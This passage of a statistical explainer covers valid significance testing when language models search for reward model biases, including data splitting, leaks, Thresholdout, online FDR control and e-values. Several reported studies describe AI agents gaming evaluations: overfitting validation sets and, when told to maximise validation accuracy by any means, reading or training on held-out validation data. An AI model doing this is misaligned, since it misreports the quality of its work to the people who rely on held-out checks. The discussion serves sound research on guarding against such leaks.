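A full test is better when the list is short, or when the researcher fixed the list in advance and already has all the measurements. If the search generated or changed candidates in response to the data, a full test with the usual correction isn't valid.

### Recovering information from the search data

Data carving is meant to waste less data than splitting. The researcher still selects candidates on one part of the data, but tests each one on all of it, using the distribution of the data conditional on that candidate having been selected. *Optimal Inference After Model Selection* (2014), which introduced the method, illustrates it with two measurements of the same quantity, where the analysis goes ahead only if the first exceeds 3. If the true value is far above 3, the first measurement was almost certain to pass, so it is nearly as informative as the second,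 and a confidence interval based on the second alone is about 41% longer than one based on both. If the true value is far below 3, the first measurement adds almost no information.

Neufeld and colleagues describe carving as strictly more powerful than splitting, but often hard to compute and lacking readily available software. Carving also requires a selection procedure fixed at the outset, as *Data fission* (2021) notes, while splitting allows any procedure. That requirement is a more basic obstacle for a search by language models, because nobody can calculate the probability that a model would still have arrived at "triple spaces between words" if a few scores had been different. Carving might be feasible for a mechanical last step, such as keeping the ten highest means from a fresh batch, but new pairs for ten survivors are cheap, and testing on them is simpler.

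### What to split

New prompts may not be independent of the old ones. Suppose a language model writes the prompts from scenarios, which are short descriptions of a situation such as "a tenant asks about a broken boiler". Prompts from one scenario resemble each other, and so do the answers. If half the boiler prompts go into the search and half into the held-out data, an attribute that happens to suit questions about boilers will do well on both. Zhao and colleagues' general rule for clustered data is to assign whole clusters at random, which here means keeping all the prompts from a scenario together.

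Confirming such an attribute is correct if the claim is only about boiler prompts, where it does raise the reward. But more prompts from the same scenarios add little evidence for a claim about housing advice in general.

Clustering also distorts the test within the held-out data. Suppose the 32 held-out prompts come from four scenarios, eight from each, and reward differences within a scenario have a correlation of 0.2. The variance of the mean is then 1 + 7 × 0.2 = 2.4 times what the t-test assumes, so the 32 pairs carry about as much information as 13 independent ones. At a nominal threshold of 0.005, a candidate bias with no real effect passes roughly 5% of the time. Averaging within scenarios and testing the averages corrects this, but four averages are too few for a useful test. Thirty-two scenarios with one prompt each would be a much better held-out set at about the same cost.

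The base responses that the rewriter edits also need to be split between search and confirmation. If a base response with an unusually low score served as the version without the attribute and helped a candidate pass the search, reusing it will help that candidate again in confirmation, even with a new rewrite.

The same applies to any example a language model read while proposing or varying candidates, and to worked examples in the rewriter's instructions. In Wang and colleagues' search, a typo in one sampled response led to the triple-space candidate, so that response can't count as evidence for any candidate derived from it.

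A safe order is to write all the scenarios first, remove near-duplicates, randomly assign each scenario to one part, and only then generate prompts and responses. Asking for a second batch of scenarios after the search is riskier, because a language model given the same instructions may return near copies of the first batch.

### Common leaks

A leak is any route by which held-out results influence what the researcher tests or reports. Zhao and colleagues require that the choice of hypotheses and test statistics depend only on the search part of the data, and they recommend making that choice with an explicit algorithm. *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2014) observes that fresh data are costly, so analysts often reuse even their test data, for example to tune parameters.

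Tuning a search this way is easy to do by accident. A team might run it with three, five and eight rounds, test each run's ten survivors on the same held-out prompts, and publish the run with the most confirmed biases. Each run looks valid on its own, but the team has tested thirty candidates. A threshold of 0.05/30 would correct for this if all three lists existed before anyone saw a held-out result, but not if the team chose eight rounds because five had done better than three on the held-out prompts.

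Rewording a candidate after seeing its held-out results also leaks information. Suppose "gives exact figures" fails with a p-value of 0.02. The researcher notices that it did well on medical prompts and changes it to "gives exact dosages", which passes. The held-out data suggested this new candidate, so it must be tested on fresh data. Removing faulty rewrites is harmless if the rule for removal ignores the scores and applies to every candidate, but checking the rewrites only for candidates that narrowly failed will skew the results.

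Redrawing the split is also a leak. Cox recognised that two people who analyse the same data by the same method can get different answers if they split it differently. Vovk split simulated datasets at random 100 times each and found that, for effects of medium strength, significance depended heavily on the split. Anyone free to try several splits can therefore often find one that gives a significant result. The simple defence is to fix the split before the search begins. Vovk instead proposes averaging e-values over many splits, since an average of e-values is itself an e-value. But with language models, every new split would require a new search.

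All ten survivors can be tested together on the held-out data without causing a leak. Nakkiran and Błasiok confirm that a whole family of hypotheses can share a held-out set in this way. Testing an eleventh hypothesis on the same set after seeing the results needs further protection.

### The three-way split

A researcher may have good reason to change something after seeing fresh results, such as the wording of an attribute, the number of survivors or the instructions to the rewriter. A three-way split allows this. The search part produces the candidates, and the researcher can use the validation part as often as they like to guide these choices. The test part is left unused until the list, the wordings and the analysis are all fixed. The researcher then uses it once and reports only the p-values from that test. They are valid for the same reason as before, with the search and validation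 data together now serving as the search data. If validation leaves four candidates, the final Bonferroni threshold is 0.05/4 = 0.0125.

In Kaggle's machine learning competitions, as Dwork and colleagues describe them, participants repeatedly submit models and see each one's score on a fixed test set. At the end, the organisers score the best entries on another set that nobody has used. Comparing the two sets of scores often shows that participants overfitted to the first test set. Nakkiran and Błasiok likewise suggest keeping a further held-out set only for the p-values a researcher will publish. Such a set also gives estimates of bias strength that selection has not inflated.

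A researcher who uses validation only as another filter, and doesn't expect to change anything after it, should put all the new pairs into one test instead of reserving a third part of the data for a final test. With 64 new pairs, a single test at 0.005 confirms a survivor that is a real bias of the strength assumed above with probability 0.83. If the researcher instead uses 32 pairs for validation at 0.05, after which seven candidates remain, and the other 32 for a final test at 0.05/7, the probability falls to 0.41.

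## Why repeated rounds of proposals break significance tests

Calculating a p-value assumes that the same candidate bias would have been tested whatever the sample showed. Searching for several rounds on the same prompts violates this assumption, because the proposer reads the earlier results and would have proposed something else if they had been different. Dwork and colleagues point out that a single round of feedback is enough to produce a badly wrong estimate.

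### Sixteen attributes with no effect

Suppose a researcher measures 16 attributes that have no effect on the reward, such as "mentions a colour", on the same 32 prompts. Dividing each attribute's mean reward difference by its standard error gives a z-score, which is roughly a random draw from a standard normal distribution. The average distance of such a z-score from zero is $\sqrt{2/\pi}$, or about 0.8. This corresponds to a one-sided p-value of 0.21, which is too weak to report as a finding.

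The researcher now reverses every attribute that leaned downwards. If answers that mention a colour happened to score lower, the attribute becomes "mentions no colour". All 16 z-scores are now positive and average 0.8. Finally, the researcher combines the 16 into a single attribute and tests it on the same prompts. The sum of the 16 reward differences is 16 times the average difference, but its standard error is only $\sqrt{16}$ times as large, because independent errors partly cancel. The expected z-score is therefore

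$$\frac{16 \times 0.8}{\sqrt{16}} = 0.8 \times \sqrt{16} = 3.2,$$

with a p-value of about 0.0007. On fresh prompts the expected z-score is zero.

Correcting for the number of tests doesn't fix this. If the researcher reports only the combined attribute and tests it at 0.05, it passes more than 99% of the time. Counting all 17 tests lowers the threshold to 0.05/17, and it still passes about 76% of the time. Even at 0.05/320, it passes about 24% of the time. The Bonferroni proof assumes that each true null has at most an $\alpha/m$ chance of passing, but this null has a far higher chance because the researcher used the same data to construct the combined attribute.

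A valid count would include every attribute the researcher might have ended up with. Sixteen attributes, each in one of two directions, can combine in $2^{16}$ = 65,536 ways. At a threshold of 0.05/65,536, the combined attribute needs a z-score of 4.8, which it reaches less than 1% of the time.

Nakkiran and Błasiok give a general version, in which a scientist tests many variables for correlation with an outcome and then combines them according to the signs of the results. If the list of hypotheses is fixed, the sample needs to grow only with the logarithm of their number. They show that the same method may need exponentially more data under adaptive testing. Testing each hypothesis on a different random subset of the data doesn't help. They see the example as a model of a mistake an honest but careless scientist could make.

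### When a language model does the combining

The figure of 3.2 holds only if the 16 z-scores are independent and the effects are additive. If the attributes were 16 wordings of one idea, combining them would leave the z-score near 0.8. A reward model's response to 16 simultaneous edits may also be quite different from the sum of its responses to each edit.

The chance effects must also repeat when the attributes are tested again. Some of the chance variation comes from the prompts, since an attribute with no average effect may still score well on these 32, and this part recurs whenever the researcher reuses them. The rest comes from the wording of each rewrite and changes with every new rewrite. If each source contributes half of the variance, the expected z-score of the combined attribute falls from 3.2 to 1.6.

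A language model that merges promising attributes does roughly the same thing, though it will probably drop attributes with negative estimates instead of reversing them. With eight left, the expected z-score is 0.8 × √8, or about 2.3, for a p-value of about 0.01. Mutation has a similar effect. A variation on an attribute leads to many of the same edits, so on the same prompts it shares much of its parent's chance error. Keeping the variation only if it scores higher adds some more. This can happen without the proposer intending it, because the proposer is searching for high measured bias strength, and exploiting chance patterns in reused prompts is one way to get it.

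### The cost of feedback in bits

The count of 65,536 is an instance of a general rule. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, prove that the damage from feedback depends on how many different messages the proposer could have received. Suppose the held-out data have returned $b$ bits by the time the proposer writes its final candidate. There are at most $2^b$ possible messages, and so at most $2^b$ possible final candidates. If each would have a chance of at most $\beta$ of passing when its null hypothesis is true, the union bound gives

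$$P(\text{false discovery}) \le 2^b \beta.$$

Ten pass/fail answers give ten bits of information, which can raise the chance of a false positive by a factor of up to 1,024. The final candidate therefore needs a p-value of at most 0.05/1,024, or about 0.00005, which corresponds to a z-score of 3.9. A Bonferroni correction for eleven tests would require a z-score of only 2.6.

Numerical scores require a much larger correction for multiple testing. A score with three digits has about a thousand possible values, so ten scores can multiply the correction by up to $10^{30}$. A real proposer presumably uses the feedback much less effectively than this limit assumes, but nobody can calculate how much less. A researcher who wants a guarantee therefore has to either apply the full correction or restrict the feedback.

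### The Generic Holdout

Nakkiran and Błasiok take the second option with a method they call the Generic Holdout. The researcher explores one part of the data freely and tests candidates on the other part one at a time, learning only whether each one passes. The researcher stops after $k$ passes or $s$ tests. If each test has a false-positive probability of at most $p$, the probability of any false discovery is at most $s^k p$.

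For $k = 1$ this is the ordinary Bonferroni correction, even though the researcher chooses each candidate after seeing the results of the previous ones. The correction still applies because every result before the first pass is "fail", so the researcher could have written the same list in advance by assuming that each candidate would fail.

Each further pass the researcher wants to allow divides the significance threshold by $s$. With $s = 320$ submissions and a target of 0.05, the threshold is 0.00016 for one pass, about $5 \times 10^{-7}$ for two and $1.5 \times 10^{-9}$ for three. Detecting a bias strength of 0.3 standard deviations with a power of 0.8 then requires about 220, 370 and 510 held-out pairs, respectively. These counts use a normal approximation, which is less trustworthy for such small p-values.

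In exchange, the researcher gives up the p-value and the estimate of bias strength, and can't tell a candidate that narrowly failed from one that was far from passing. A search that uses bias strength to decide which candidates to vary would have to estimate it from the exploration data. The method also has to stop after a few discoveries, so it suits a search for one serious bias better than a broad audit.

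### Differential privacy and Thresholdout

A researcher who wants numerical results from held-out data can add noise to those results. The theory comes from differential privacy, which aims to publish statistics about a dataset without revealing any one person's record. An algorithm is $\varepsilon$-differentially private if changing one record multiplies the probability of any output by at most $e^\varepsilon$. Anything computed from a private output alone is also private, including the next candidate a language model writes after reading it. That candidate can depend only slightly on any single held-out pair, which limits how closely it can fit chance patterns in the sample.

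Dwork and colleagues turned this into a guarantee in 2014. Suppose there are $n$ held-out pairs and each fixed null candidate passes with probability at most $\beta$. If the whole exchange is private with $\varepsilon \le \sqrt{\ln(1/\beta)/2n}$, a null candidate chosen through that exchange passes with probability at most $3\sqrt{\beta}$. Setting $\beta$ to 0.00028 therefore limits this probability to about 0.05. With 1,000 pairs, the total $\varepsilon$ can then be at most about 0.064. If the researcher divides it evenly among ten answers, each reported mean, on a scale from 0 to 1, needs random noise with an average size of about 0.16, which would hide most of the effects the researcher is looking for.

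Thresholdout, from the 2015 paper, economises by adding noise only when the held-out data disagree with the exploration data. The researcher chooses a threshold $T$, a noise level and a budget $B$. Each query asks for the mean of some quantity between 0 and 1, so reward differences would have to be clipped and rescaled first. The algorithm then works as follows:

1. Add random noise to $T$.
2. For each query, compute the mean on the exploration data and on the held-out data.
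3. If the two means differ by less than the noisy threshold plus some fresh noise, return the exploration mean. The researcher learns only that the two roughly agree.
4. Otherwise, return the held-out mean with noise added, reduce $B$ by one, and draw new noise for the threshold.
5. Stop answering when $B$ reaches zero.

The budget pays only for candidates that overfitted the exploration data, so the number of other queries can be enormous.

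Dwork and colleagues tested Thresholdout on pure noise. They generated 10,000 random variables with no relation to a binary label and split the data into two halves of 10,000 examples each. An analyst kept the variables that correlated with the label in the same direction in both halves, then combined the 500 strongest into a classifier. On the reused held-out half, the classifier appeared more than 63% accurate, although its true accuracy was 50%. This is the example of the 16 attributes on a larger scale. When the analyst could access the held-out half only through Thresholdout, the overfitting essentially disappeared.

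The experiment used less noise than the proof requires, and the paper says the settings in its proof are not meant to be used directly. For 320 queries, a budget of 10, and answers within 0.1 of the truth with 95% confidence, the theorem requires about 16 million held-out pairs. By a standard bound, a fresh sample for every query would require about 470 pairs per query, or about 150,000 in total. Thresholdout becomes attractive when there are far more queries and new data are scarce, as with a fixed set of medical records.

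### Fresh prompts in every round

Reusing the same prompts across rounds saves very little in a reward model search, because every candidate needs its own rewrites anyway. If a search tests 320 candidates in five rounds of 64, using new prompts in every round requires 160 prompts and their base responses instead of 32, but the number of rewrites stays the same. Wang and colleagues' search avoided the problem of the combined attribute by drawing a new batch of prompts for each round.

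Fresh prompts make each p-value valid again, but false positives still accumulate across rounds. If none of the 320 candidates has an effect, the five rounds still pass 16 of them on average at a threshold of 0.05, as a single wide round would. Bonferroni at 0.05/320 now works, because a null candidate's chance of passing on new prompts is at most 0.05/320 regardless of what happened in earlier rounds. But the researcher has to fix the total of 320 in advance. A search that continues until it has found enough biases needs other methods, such as e-values or online testing.

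Those tools don't make a search on reused prompts reliable either, because reusing data violates the assumption behind them. Dwork and colleagues note that procedures for controlling the FDR over a sequence of tests require each test to keep its statistical properties given the earlier outcomes.

Reusing prompts does some harm even if a clean held-out test follows, because candidates that fit chance patterns in the sample take up places among those that survive to that test.

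### The evidence from reused test sets

Machine learning researchers have reused the same test sets for years, with milder consequences than the worst case in theory. *The Benchmark Lottery* (2021) describes that case: a designer who sees each model's result before building the next can raise measured accuracy by an amount of order $\sqrt{i/N}$ after $i$ models on $N$ test points. For 320 models and 50,000 test points, that is about 8 percentage points.

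*Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019) built new test sets for two heavily used image collections, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, following the original procedure for each. Accuracy fell by 3 to 15 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and by 11 to 14 on ImageNet. But the models' ranking barely changed, and each point gained on the old test set corresponded to 1.7 points on the new one for CIFAR-10 and 1.1 for ImageNet. If researchers had merely been fitting the old test sets, later gains should have been smaller on the new ones. The paper instead attributes the drop to slightly harder images in the new sets.

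Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues (2019) examined 120 Kaggle competitions in *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* and found little sign of overfitting, although Dwork and colleagues had cited Kaggle's competitions as clear evidence of it in 2014. Even among the best submissions, the effect of overfitting was typically below one percentage point of accuracy.

This is good evidence that reusing a large test set rarely ruins a ranking of models. It is much weaker evidence about significance tests for reward model biases, partly because the samples can be much smaller. *Rip van Winkle's Razor* (2021) puts the typical machine learning test set at ten thousand points or more, while a search for biases may use 32 prompts. The worst-case formula gives no limit for a sample that small. Among the competitions that Roelofs and colleagues set aside as outliers, one had a public test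 set of 90 examples, and another had about 4,000 recordings from only seven people.

A ranking can also survive errors that a significance test can't. When models differ by several points, an inflation of half a point changes little, but a test of whether an effect is above zero can fail because of a very small inflation. Roelofs and colleagues' own data suggest as much. They calculated p-values for the gap between each submission's two scores, and in most of the popular competitions they studied closely, small p-values were more common than chance predicted, especially among the top submissions. (They caution that their chance model was highly idealised, since many submissions resemble one another.)

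Not all proposed explanations for the robustness carry over to tests of bias strength. *The advantages of multiple classes for reducing overfitting from test set reuse* (2019) shows that overfitting is harder when a classifier has many possible labels, but a test of bias strength has no obvious counterpart to this protection. The paper also stresses that how researchers access a test set matters, as well as how often, and that in principle a few queries can cause substantial overfitting.

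More recent studies of tuning fit the same pattern. *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization* (2025) found no overtuning in about 60% of runs. Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026), in *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*, trained 36,000 models and compared choosing settings on a validation set with choosing them on the test set. Choosing on the test set inflated scores by less than the ordinary variation between runs in 20 of the 24 comparisons in their main analysis, and rankings hardly changed. However, each run chose among 30 random configurations, so no result influenced a later proposal. The study therefore measures the effect of selecting the best configuration, which is milder than the effect of using earlier results to guide later proposals.

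### Language model agents that search against a validation set

*What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (Bertran, Roth and Wu, 2026) studied the adaptive case directly. Agents based on Claude Opus spent up to several hundred iterations improving a model, and saw its score on a validation set after each attempt. One of the eight tasks was training a reward model, with 5,000 validation examples. On all eight tasks, performance on a separate holdout set closely followed performance on the validation set. The agents did just as well when the only feedback was whether a model had beaten the previous best.

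The proposed explanation is that successful strategies are short, so they can't contain much information about chance patterns in a validation set. A second agent, which saw only the training data and a 32-token summary of the strategy, matched the original agent's result to within 5% at 38 of 41 checkpoints.

The same argument applies to attributes, which are shorter still. For example, "Triple spaces between words" has four words. A vocabulary of 2,000 words allows about $1.6 \times 10^{13}$ phrases of that length, and a Bonferroni correction for all of them would cover any such attribute, however many rounds of feedback produced it. At a bias strength of 0.3 standard deviations, about 830 pairs would give a power of 0.8. The researcher would have to fix the vocabulary and the rewriter's instructions beforehand, and a p-value near $3 \times 10^{-15}$ is reliable only if the test is accurate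 that far into the tail. But the calculation suggests that a few hundred more prompts can offset a lot of adaptivity.

The agents' restraint depended on what they could see. When Bertran and colleagues gave them the validation examples themselves and told them to maximise validation performance by any means, the validation result was more than 10% better than the holdout result at 38 of 102 checkpoints. The agents had often trained on the validation examples. A proposer that reads individual responses alongside their scores has similar access.

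In *cua-speedrun* (2026), a coding agent overfitted a much smaller validation set, the results of six models on 107 computer-use tasks. It could use these results while looking for ways to estimate a model's score on all the tasks from only 32 of them. Its only feedback on each method was the average error in predicting each of the six models' scores from the other five models. Over 34 candidate methods, that error fell from 2.43 percentage points to 0.01, while the error on a seventh model, whose results the agent never saw, rose from 3.90 to 4.00. One held-out model gives only a rough estimate of the true error, but the near-perfect fit to the other six clearly didn't carry over.

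*VibeTraining-Bench* (2026) also found that the agents with the best validation scores often did not have the best test scores. For example, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 59.2% on validation problems from AIME, a mathematics competition, but 50.8% on the 2026 test problems. GLM-5.2 scored 63.3% on the same test problems. The two sets of problems may differ in difficulty or content, so the drop can't be attributed to overfitting alone.

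A reward model search that reused its 32 prompts would be closer in sample size to the six models in *cua-speedrun* than to the 5,000 validation examples in Bertran and colleagues' reward modelling task. The effects it tested for would also be much smaller than the gains available to an agent that can double a model's score by choosing a better architecture.

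## Methods that stay valid while the search continues

Using new prompts in every round keeps each p-value valid, and a reward model can score new prompts until the query budget runs out. But a researcher who doesn't know the number of rounds in advance still needs a rule for dividing the permitted error among the rounds.

### Shrinking shares of the error budget

The simplest rule is called alpha spending. Each round gets a share of the error budget, and the shares add up to no more than the total. For an FWER of 0.05, the first round could get 0.05/2, the second 0.05/4, the third 0.05/8 and so on. Within a round, Bonferroni or Holm divides the share among the candidates. However long the search runs,

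$$\frac{0.05}{2} + \frac{0.05}{4} + \frac{0.05}{8} + \dots \le 0.05.$$

The proof again uses the union bound, and it holds as long as every round uses new prompts. The proposer can read every earlier score, the number of candidates in a round can depend on earlier results, and the researcher can stop at any time.

With 64 candidates per round, the threshold is about 0.0004 in the first round and 0.00002 in the fifth. If the researcher had fixed a total of 320 candidates in advance, it would be 0.00016 in every round. Detecting a bias of 0.3 standard deviations with a power of 0.8 takes about 195 pairs in the first round, 265 in the fifth and 355 in the tenth (using a normal approximation), so the number of pairs needed grows much more slowly than the threshold shrinks.

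Halving puts half of the budget into the first round, when the proposer has learned the least. Shares proportional to 1, 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on also have a finite sum, so they can be scaled to total 0.05. They then give the tenth round about six times as much as halving does.

### Online control of the false discovery rate

Alpha spending sets the same threshold for the next round whether the search has just confirmed five biases or none. That makes sense for controlling the FWER, but the FDR is the expected share of discoveries that are false, so each real discovery allows some error later.

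*Online control of the false discovery rate in biomedical research* (2018) describes online FDR methods in terms of a budget called alpha-wealth. Each test uses up some of this budget, and each discovery restores some of it. As long as discoveries keep coming, testing can continue indefinitely without the thresholds shrinking towards zero.

The best-known of these methods is probably LORD (levels based on recent discovery), which Javanmard and Montanari introduced in *On Online Control of False Discovery Rate* (2015). It decides on each candidate as soon as the p-value arrives and never revises the decision. Sargsyan (2025), in *Structural Enforcement of Statistical Rigor in AI-Driven Discovery*, gives the threshold for test number $t$ as

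$$\alpha_t = \gamma_t W_0 + (\alpha - W_0)\sum_{j:\,\tau_j < t} \gamma_{t-\tau_j}.$$

Here $\alpha$ is the target FDR, $W_0$ is the initial wealth, and $\tau_1, \tau_2, \dots$ are the positions of the discoveries so far. The numbers $\gamma_1, \gamma_2, \dots$ are non-negative, decreasing and add up to 1. The first term gradually spends the initial wealth. Each discovery adds another term, which is largest for the next test and shrinks after that.

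With a target of 0.05, an initial wealth of 0.025 and the standard sequence, the first candidate has a threshold of 0.0013. If nothing passes, the threshold falls to about 0.000003 by the 320th candidate. If the 319th passes, the threshold for the 320th returns to 0.0013. A candidate with a p-value of 0.0005 can therefore pass or fail depending on when it is tested, so it makes sense to test the most promising candidates first.

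The standard sequence also suits short searches poorly. Its first 10,000 terms sum to only 0.384, so most of the initial wealth is reserved for tests that a search with 320 candidates will never run. *Online control of the false discovery rate in biomedical research* proposes a modification for searches with an upper limit on the number of tests.

Sargsyan simulated 2,000 tests in which 10% of the effects were real. Testing each at 0.05 found 64% of the real effects with an FDR of 41%. LORD, with a target FDR of 5%, found 29% with an FDR of 1.1%. On the same distribution of p-values, Bonferroni would find about 20% of the real effects, and Benjamini–Hochberg, applied once at the end, would find about 40%. Deciding on each test immediately instead of waiting until the end therefore lowers the share of real effects found by roughly 11 percentage points.

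### What LORD's guarantee requires

Sargsyan is concerned with automated research systems, in which a language model proposes hypotheses and writes the code that tests them. The paper translates LORD's guarantee into Lean, a proof assistant that checks every step of a proof by computer, and derives four conditions that an implementation must meet:

1. The p-values are valid at every threshold, not just at 0.05.
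2. Each threshold depends only on earlier results.
3. Each null p-value is independent of earlier decisions.
4. The thresholds never spend more than the available wealth.

For LORD as people use it, with thresholds that respond to discoveries, Sargsyan's computer-checked proof establishes control only of the marginal FDR, which is the expected number of false discoveries divided by the expected number of all discoveries. A search with no discoveries counts as one in the denominator. The marginal FDR can differ a lot from the FDR. Suppose half of all searches report only one bias, a false one, while the other half report 19 real ones. The marginal FDR is 0.5/10, or 5%, but the FDR is 50%, because half of the searches return a list that is entirely false. The computer-checked proof for the ordinary FDR covers only thresholds that don't respond to discoveries. For thresholds that do, FDR control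 still relies on a conventional proof in *Online Rules for Control of False Discovery Rate and False Discovery Exceedance* (2016).

That proof also requires independent p-values, but candidates tested in the same round often share prompts and base responses. *Online False Discovery Rate Control for LORD & SAFFRON* (2021) extends the FDR guarantee to positive, local dependence, where, roughly, p-values may be positively correlated with nearby ones in the sequence but not with distant ones. A search that shares prompts within each round and replaces them between rounds seems close to meeting this condition, except when the list includes opposites such as "more detail" and "more concise".

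Sargsyan's experiments show how much these methods depend on valid p-values. In one, a system proposed five ways to improve a classifier. A t-test on overlapping slices of the data gave three of the proposals p-values below 0.0001, and all three passed LORD's thresholds. A valid test on separate data gave those three p-values of 0.125, 0.25 and 1. When there was no effect, the faulty test rejected the null hypothesis 37% of the time at a nominal 5% level. An audit that treats many prompts from one scenario as independent makes a similar mistake, and no way of allocating the error budget will correct it.

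In another experiment, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote code to train a model and knew where the validation file was. Under ordinary instructions, none of its programs tried to open the file. When the prompt rewarded only validation accuracy and told Claude to load any data it could find, every working program read the file. Once the operating system removed the file from the environment where the code ran, none could read it. A team running a reward model search should also store held-out prompts where the proposer can't access them, instead of asking it not to read them.

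Floating-point rounding can break even the fourth condition. Sargsyan found cases where it pushed a threshold above the available wealth, though only by about $6 \times 10^{-17}$. Capping each threshold at the available wealth prevents this.

### Evidence as a bet

Researchers searching a reward model for biases can usually collect evidence until the query budget runs out before judging any candidate. The difficulty is that some candidates will have been tested more than others, usually because their early results looked good. E-values are designed for evidence collected this way.

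As Madras and colleagues explain, an e-value is roughly the money a gambler has after starting with $1 and betting against the null hypothesis. If the null is true, the bet is fair or worse, so the expected amount is at most $1. A gambler who ends up with $100 was either very lucky or betting against a false hypothesis. Under a true null, the chance of reaching $100 is at most 1%, because a higher chance would raise the expected amount above $1.

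An ordinary p-value $p$ converts into an e-value by the formula

$$E = \kappa p^{\kappa - 1},$$

where the researcher chooses $\kappa$ between 0 and 1 in advance. The formula works because, if the null is true and $p$ is uniform, the expected value of $E$ is

$$\int_0^1 \kappa p^{\kappa-1}\,dp = 1.$$

A smaller $\kappa$ is a more aggressive bet. It pays more for very small p-values and loses more on the rest:

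| p-value | E-value with κ = 0.5 | E-value with κ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.71 | 0.19 |
| 0.25 | 1.0 | 0.35 |
| 0.05 | 2.2 | 1.5 |
| 0.01 | 5.0 | 6.3 |
| 0.001 | 16 | 50 |
| 0.0001 | 50 | 398 |

A p-value of 0.05 converts to an e-value of only about 2, so the conversion loses a lot of evidence. In return, e-values from successive batches can be multiplied. If a candidate has an e-value of 5 on one batch of prompts and 4 on a fresh batch, its combined e-value is 20. Multiplying is like staking all the winnings from one fair bet on the next, so the expected product remains at most 1. The running product is called an e-process.

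Multiplying p-values would not work. Two p-values of 0.2 have a product of 0.04, but a product that small occurs about 17% of the time when the null is true.

The researcher can also look at the e-process after every batch and decide whether to continue. If the null is true, the probability that the e-process *ever* reaches $1/\alpha$ is at most $\alpha$ (Ville's inequality). By contrast, a researcher who recomputes an ordinary p-value after every batch and stops once it falls below 0.05 will eventually reach that threshold even if the candidate has no effect.

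### Selecting discoveries with eBH

The eBH procedure is the counterpart of Benjamini–Hochberg for e-values. The researcher sets an upper limit $\bar{K}$ on the number of candidates and sorts the e-values from largest to smallest. The procedure then finds the largest $k$ for which

$$E^{[k]} \ge \frac{\bar{K}}{k\alpha},$$

where $E^{[k]}$ is the $k$-th largest e-value, and reports the top $k$ candidates.

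The proof is short. Every reported candidate has an e-value of at least $\bar{K}/(k\alpha)$, so each reported null adds $1/k$ to the false share, which is at most $\alpha E/\bar{K}$. The false share is therefore no more than $\alpha/\bar{K}$ times the sum of all the null e-values. There are at most $\bar{K}$ of these, each with an expected value of at most 1, so the FDR is at most $\alpha$. Expected values add up in the same way whether or not the e-values are correlated, so paraphrases, opposites and shared base responses are all harmless to the guarantee. (Paraphrases still count as separate discoveries, as they do under Benjamini–Hochberg.)

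This robustness requires much more data when each candidate has only one test. With 320 candidates and a target FDR of 0.1, ten discoveries need e-values of at least 320/(10 × 0.1) = 320. At $\kappa = 0.5$, that corresponds to a p-value of about 0.0000024, whereas Benjamini–Hochberg requires 0.0031 for ten discoveries. To detect a bias of 0.3 standard deviations with a power of 0.8, the e-value method needs about 325 pairs and Benjamini–Hochberg needs about 142.

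Even Bonferroni would be more lenient, with a threshold of 0.1/320, or about 0.0003. The eBH threshold reaches that level only with about 113 discoveries. With ten discoveries, a smaller $\kappa$ narrows the gap, but no choice of $\kappa$ raises the eBH threshold above about 0.00013. So a researcher who plans one test per candidate has little reason to convert the results to e-values.

Testing in batches changes this, because a search can stop testing weak candidates. Suppose again that 20 of the 320 candidates are real biases, and that a test on 32 pairs has a power of 0.8 at the 0.05 level for each of them. With $\kappa = 0.5$, a batch of 32 pairs typically multiplies the e-value of a real bias by about 8 and that of a null by about 0.8. Reaching an e-value of 320 then takes about three typical batches for a real bias, or four batches with p-values of 0.014 each.

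The search could test every candidate on one batch, drop those with p-values above 0.05, and test the remaining candidates, about 31, on three more batches each. This would take about 13,200 pairs, while testing every candidate on four batches would take 41,000. By a rough calculation, eBH at 0.1 would report about 14 of the 20 real biases and rarely a false one.

Splitting the data works just as well in this example. If the search keeps the best 20 candidates after the first batch and tests each on about 149 new pairs, Bonferroni also confirms about 14, with the FWER controlled at 0.05. The advantage of e-values is therefore their flexibility. With e-values, the first batch still counts as evidence, and after any batch the researcher can choose which candidates to keep testing or add new ones, as long as the total number of candidates stays within $\bar{K}$.

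### How DISCO works

The limit $\bar{K}$ is inconvenient when nobody knows how many candidates a search will test. If a researcher sets it at 320 and the search tests only 80, ten discoveries still need e-values of 320, whereas a limit of 80 would have required e-values of only 80.

Replacing $\bar{K}$ with the number of candidates actually tested, $K_{\text{obs}}$, invalidates the proof because $K_{\text{obs}}$ depends on the results. Suppose a search keeps testing a candidate while its evidence looks good, and starts a new one only when the evidence weakens. A null candidate that looks good by chance then uses up queries that would have gone to new candidates. The list of tested candidates is therefore shortest, and the required e-value lowest, in the searches where a null has a large e-value.

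DISCO, the method that Madras and colleagues propose, allows $K_{\text{obs}}$ by restricting what the search can learn from its results. Before starting, the researcher chooses $\kappa$, a maximum e-value $e_{\max}$ and a maximum number of batches per candidate, $n_{\max}$. The method then works as follows:

1. A language model, the selector, either picks a candidate that is still active or proposes a new one. A new candidate starts with an e-value of 1.
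2. For a new candidate, another model call fixes the statistical test, its direction and the null value before anyone has generated a query. Later batches use the same test.
3. A separate call writes a batch of new queries. It sees the task, the candidate, the batch size and the queries already used for that candidate, but no results.
4. The target model answers the queries, the test yields a p-value $p$, and DISCO multiplies the candidate's e-value by $\kappa p^{\kappa-1}$.
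5. DISCO freezes the candidate if its e-value has reached $e_{\max}$ or it has had $n_{\max}$ batches. A frozen candidate keeps its e-value but gets no more queries.
6. When the query budget runs out, eBH runs on all the e-values, with $K_{\text{obs}}$ in place of $\bar{K}$.

The selector receives the wording of each earlier candidate, the number of batches it has had, and a coarse bin for its e-value, but never the exact e-value or the target model's answers. The simplest version has two bins, below $e_{\max}$ and at or above it. Madras and colleagues mostly used $e_{\max} = 50$ and $n_{\max} = 3$ in their experiments with language and image models, where measured FDRs stayed well below the target. They added a third bin for e-values below 0.99, and the search abandoned candidates in that bin. The selector's conversation history is cleared at the start of every round so that no other information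 can leak through it.

### The bound and its proof

With two bins, DISCO guarantees

$$\text{FDR} \le \alpha E_A + \bar{K} P_H(n_{\max}).$$

- $\alpha$ is the level at which eBH runs at the end.
- $E_A$ is the expected e-value of a null candidate that has never reached $e_{\max}$, taken at whichever number of batches makes it largest.
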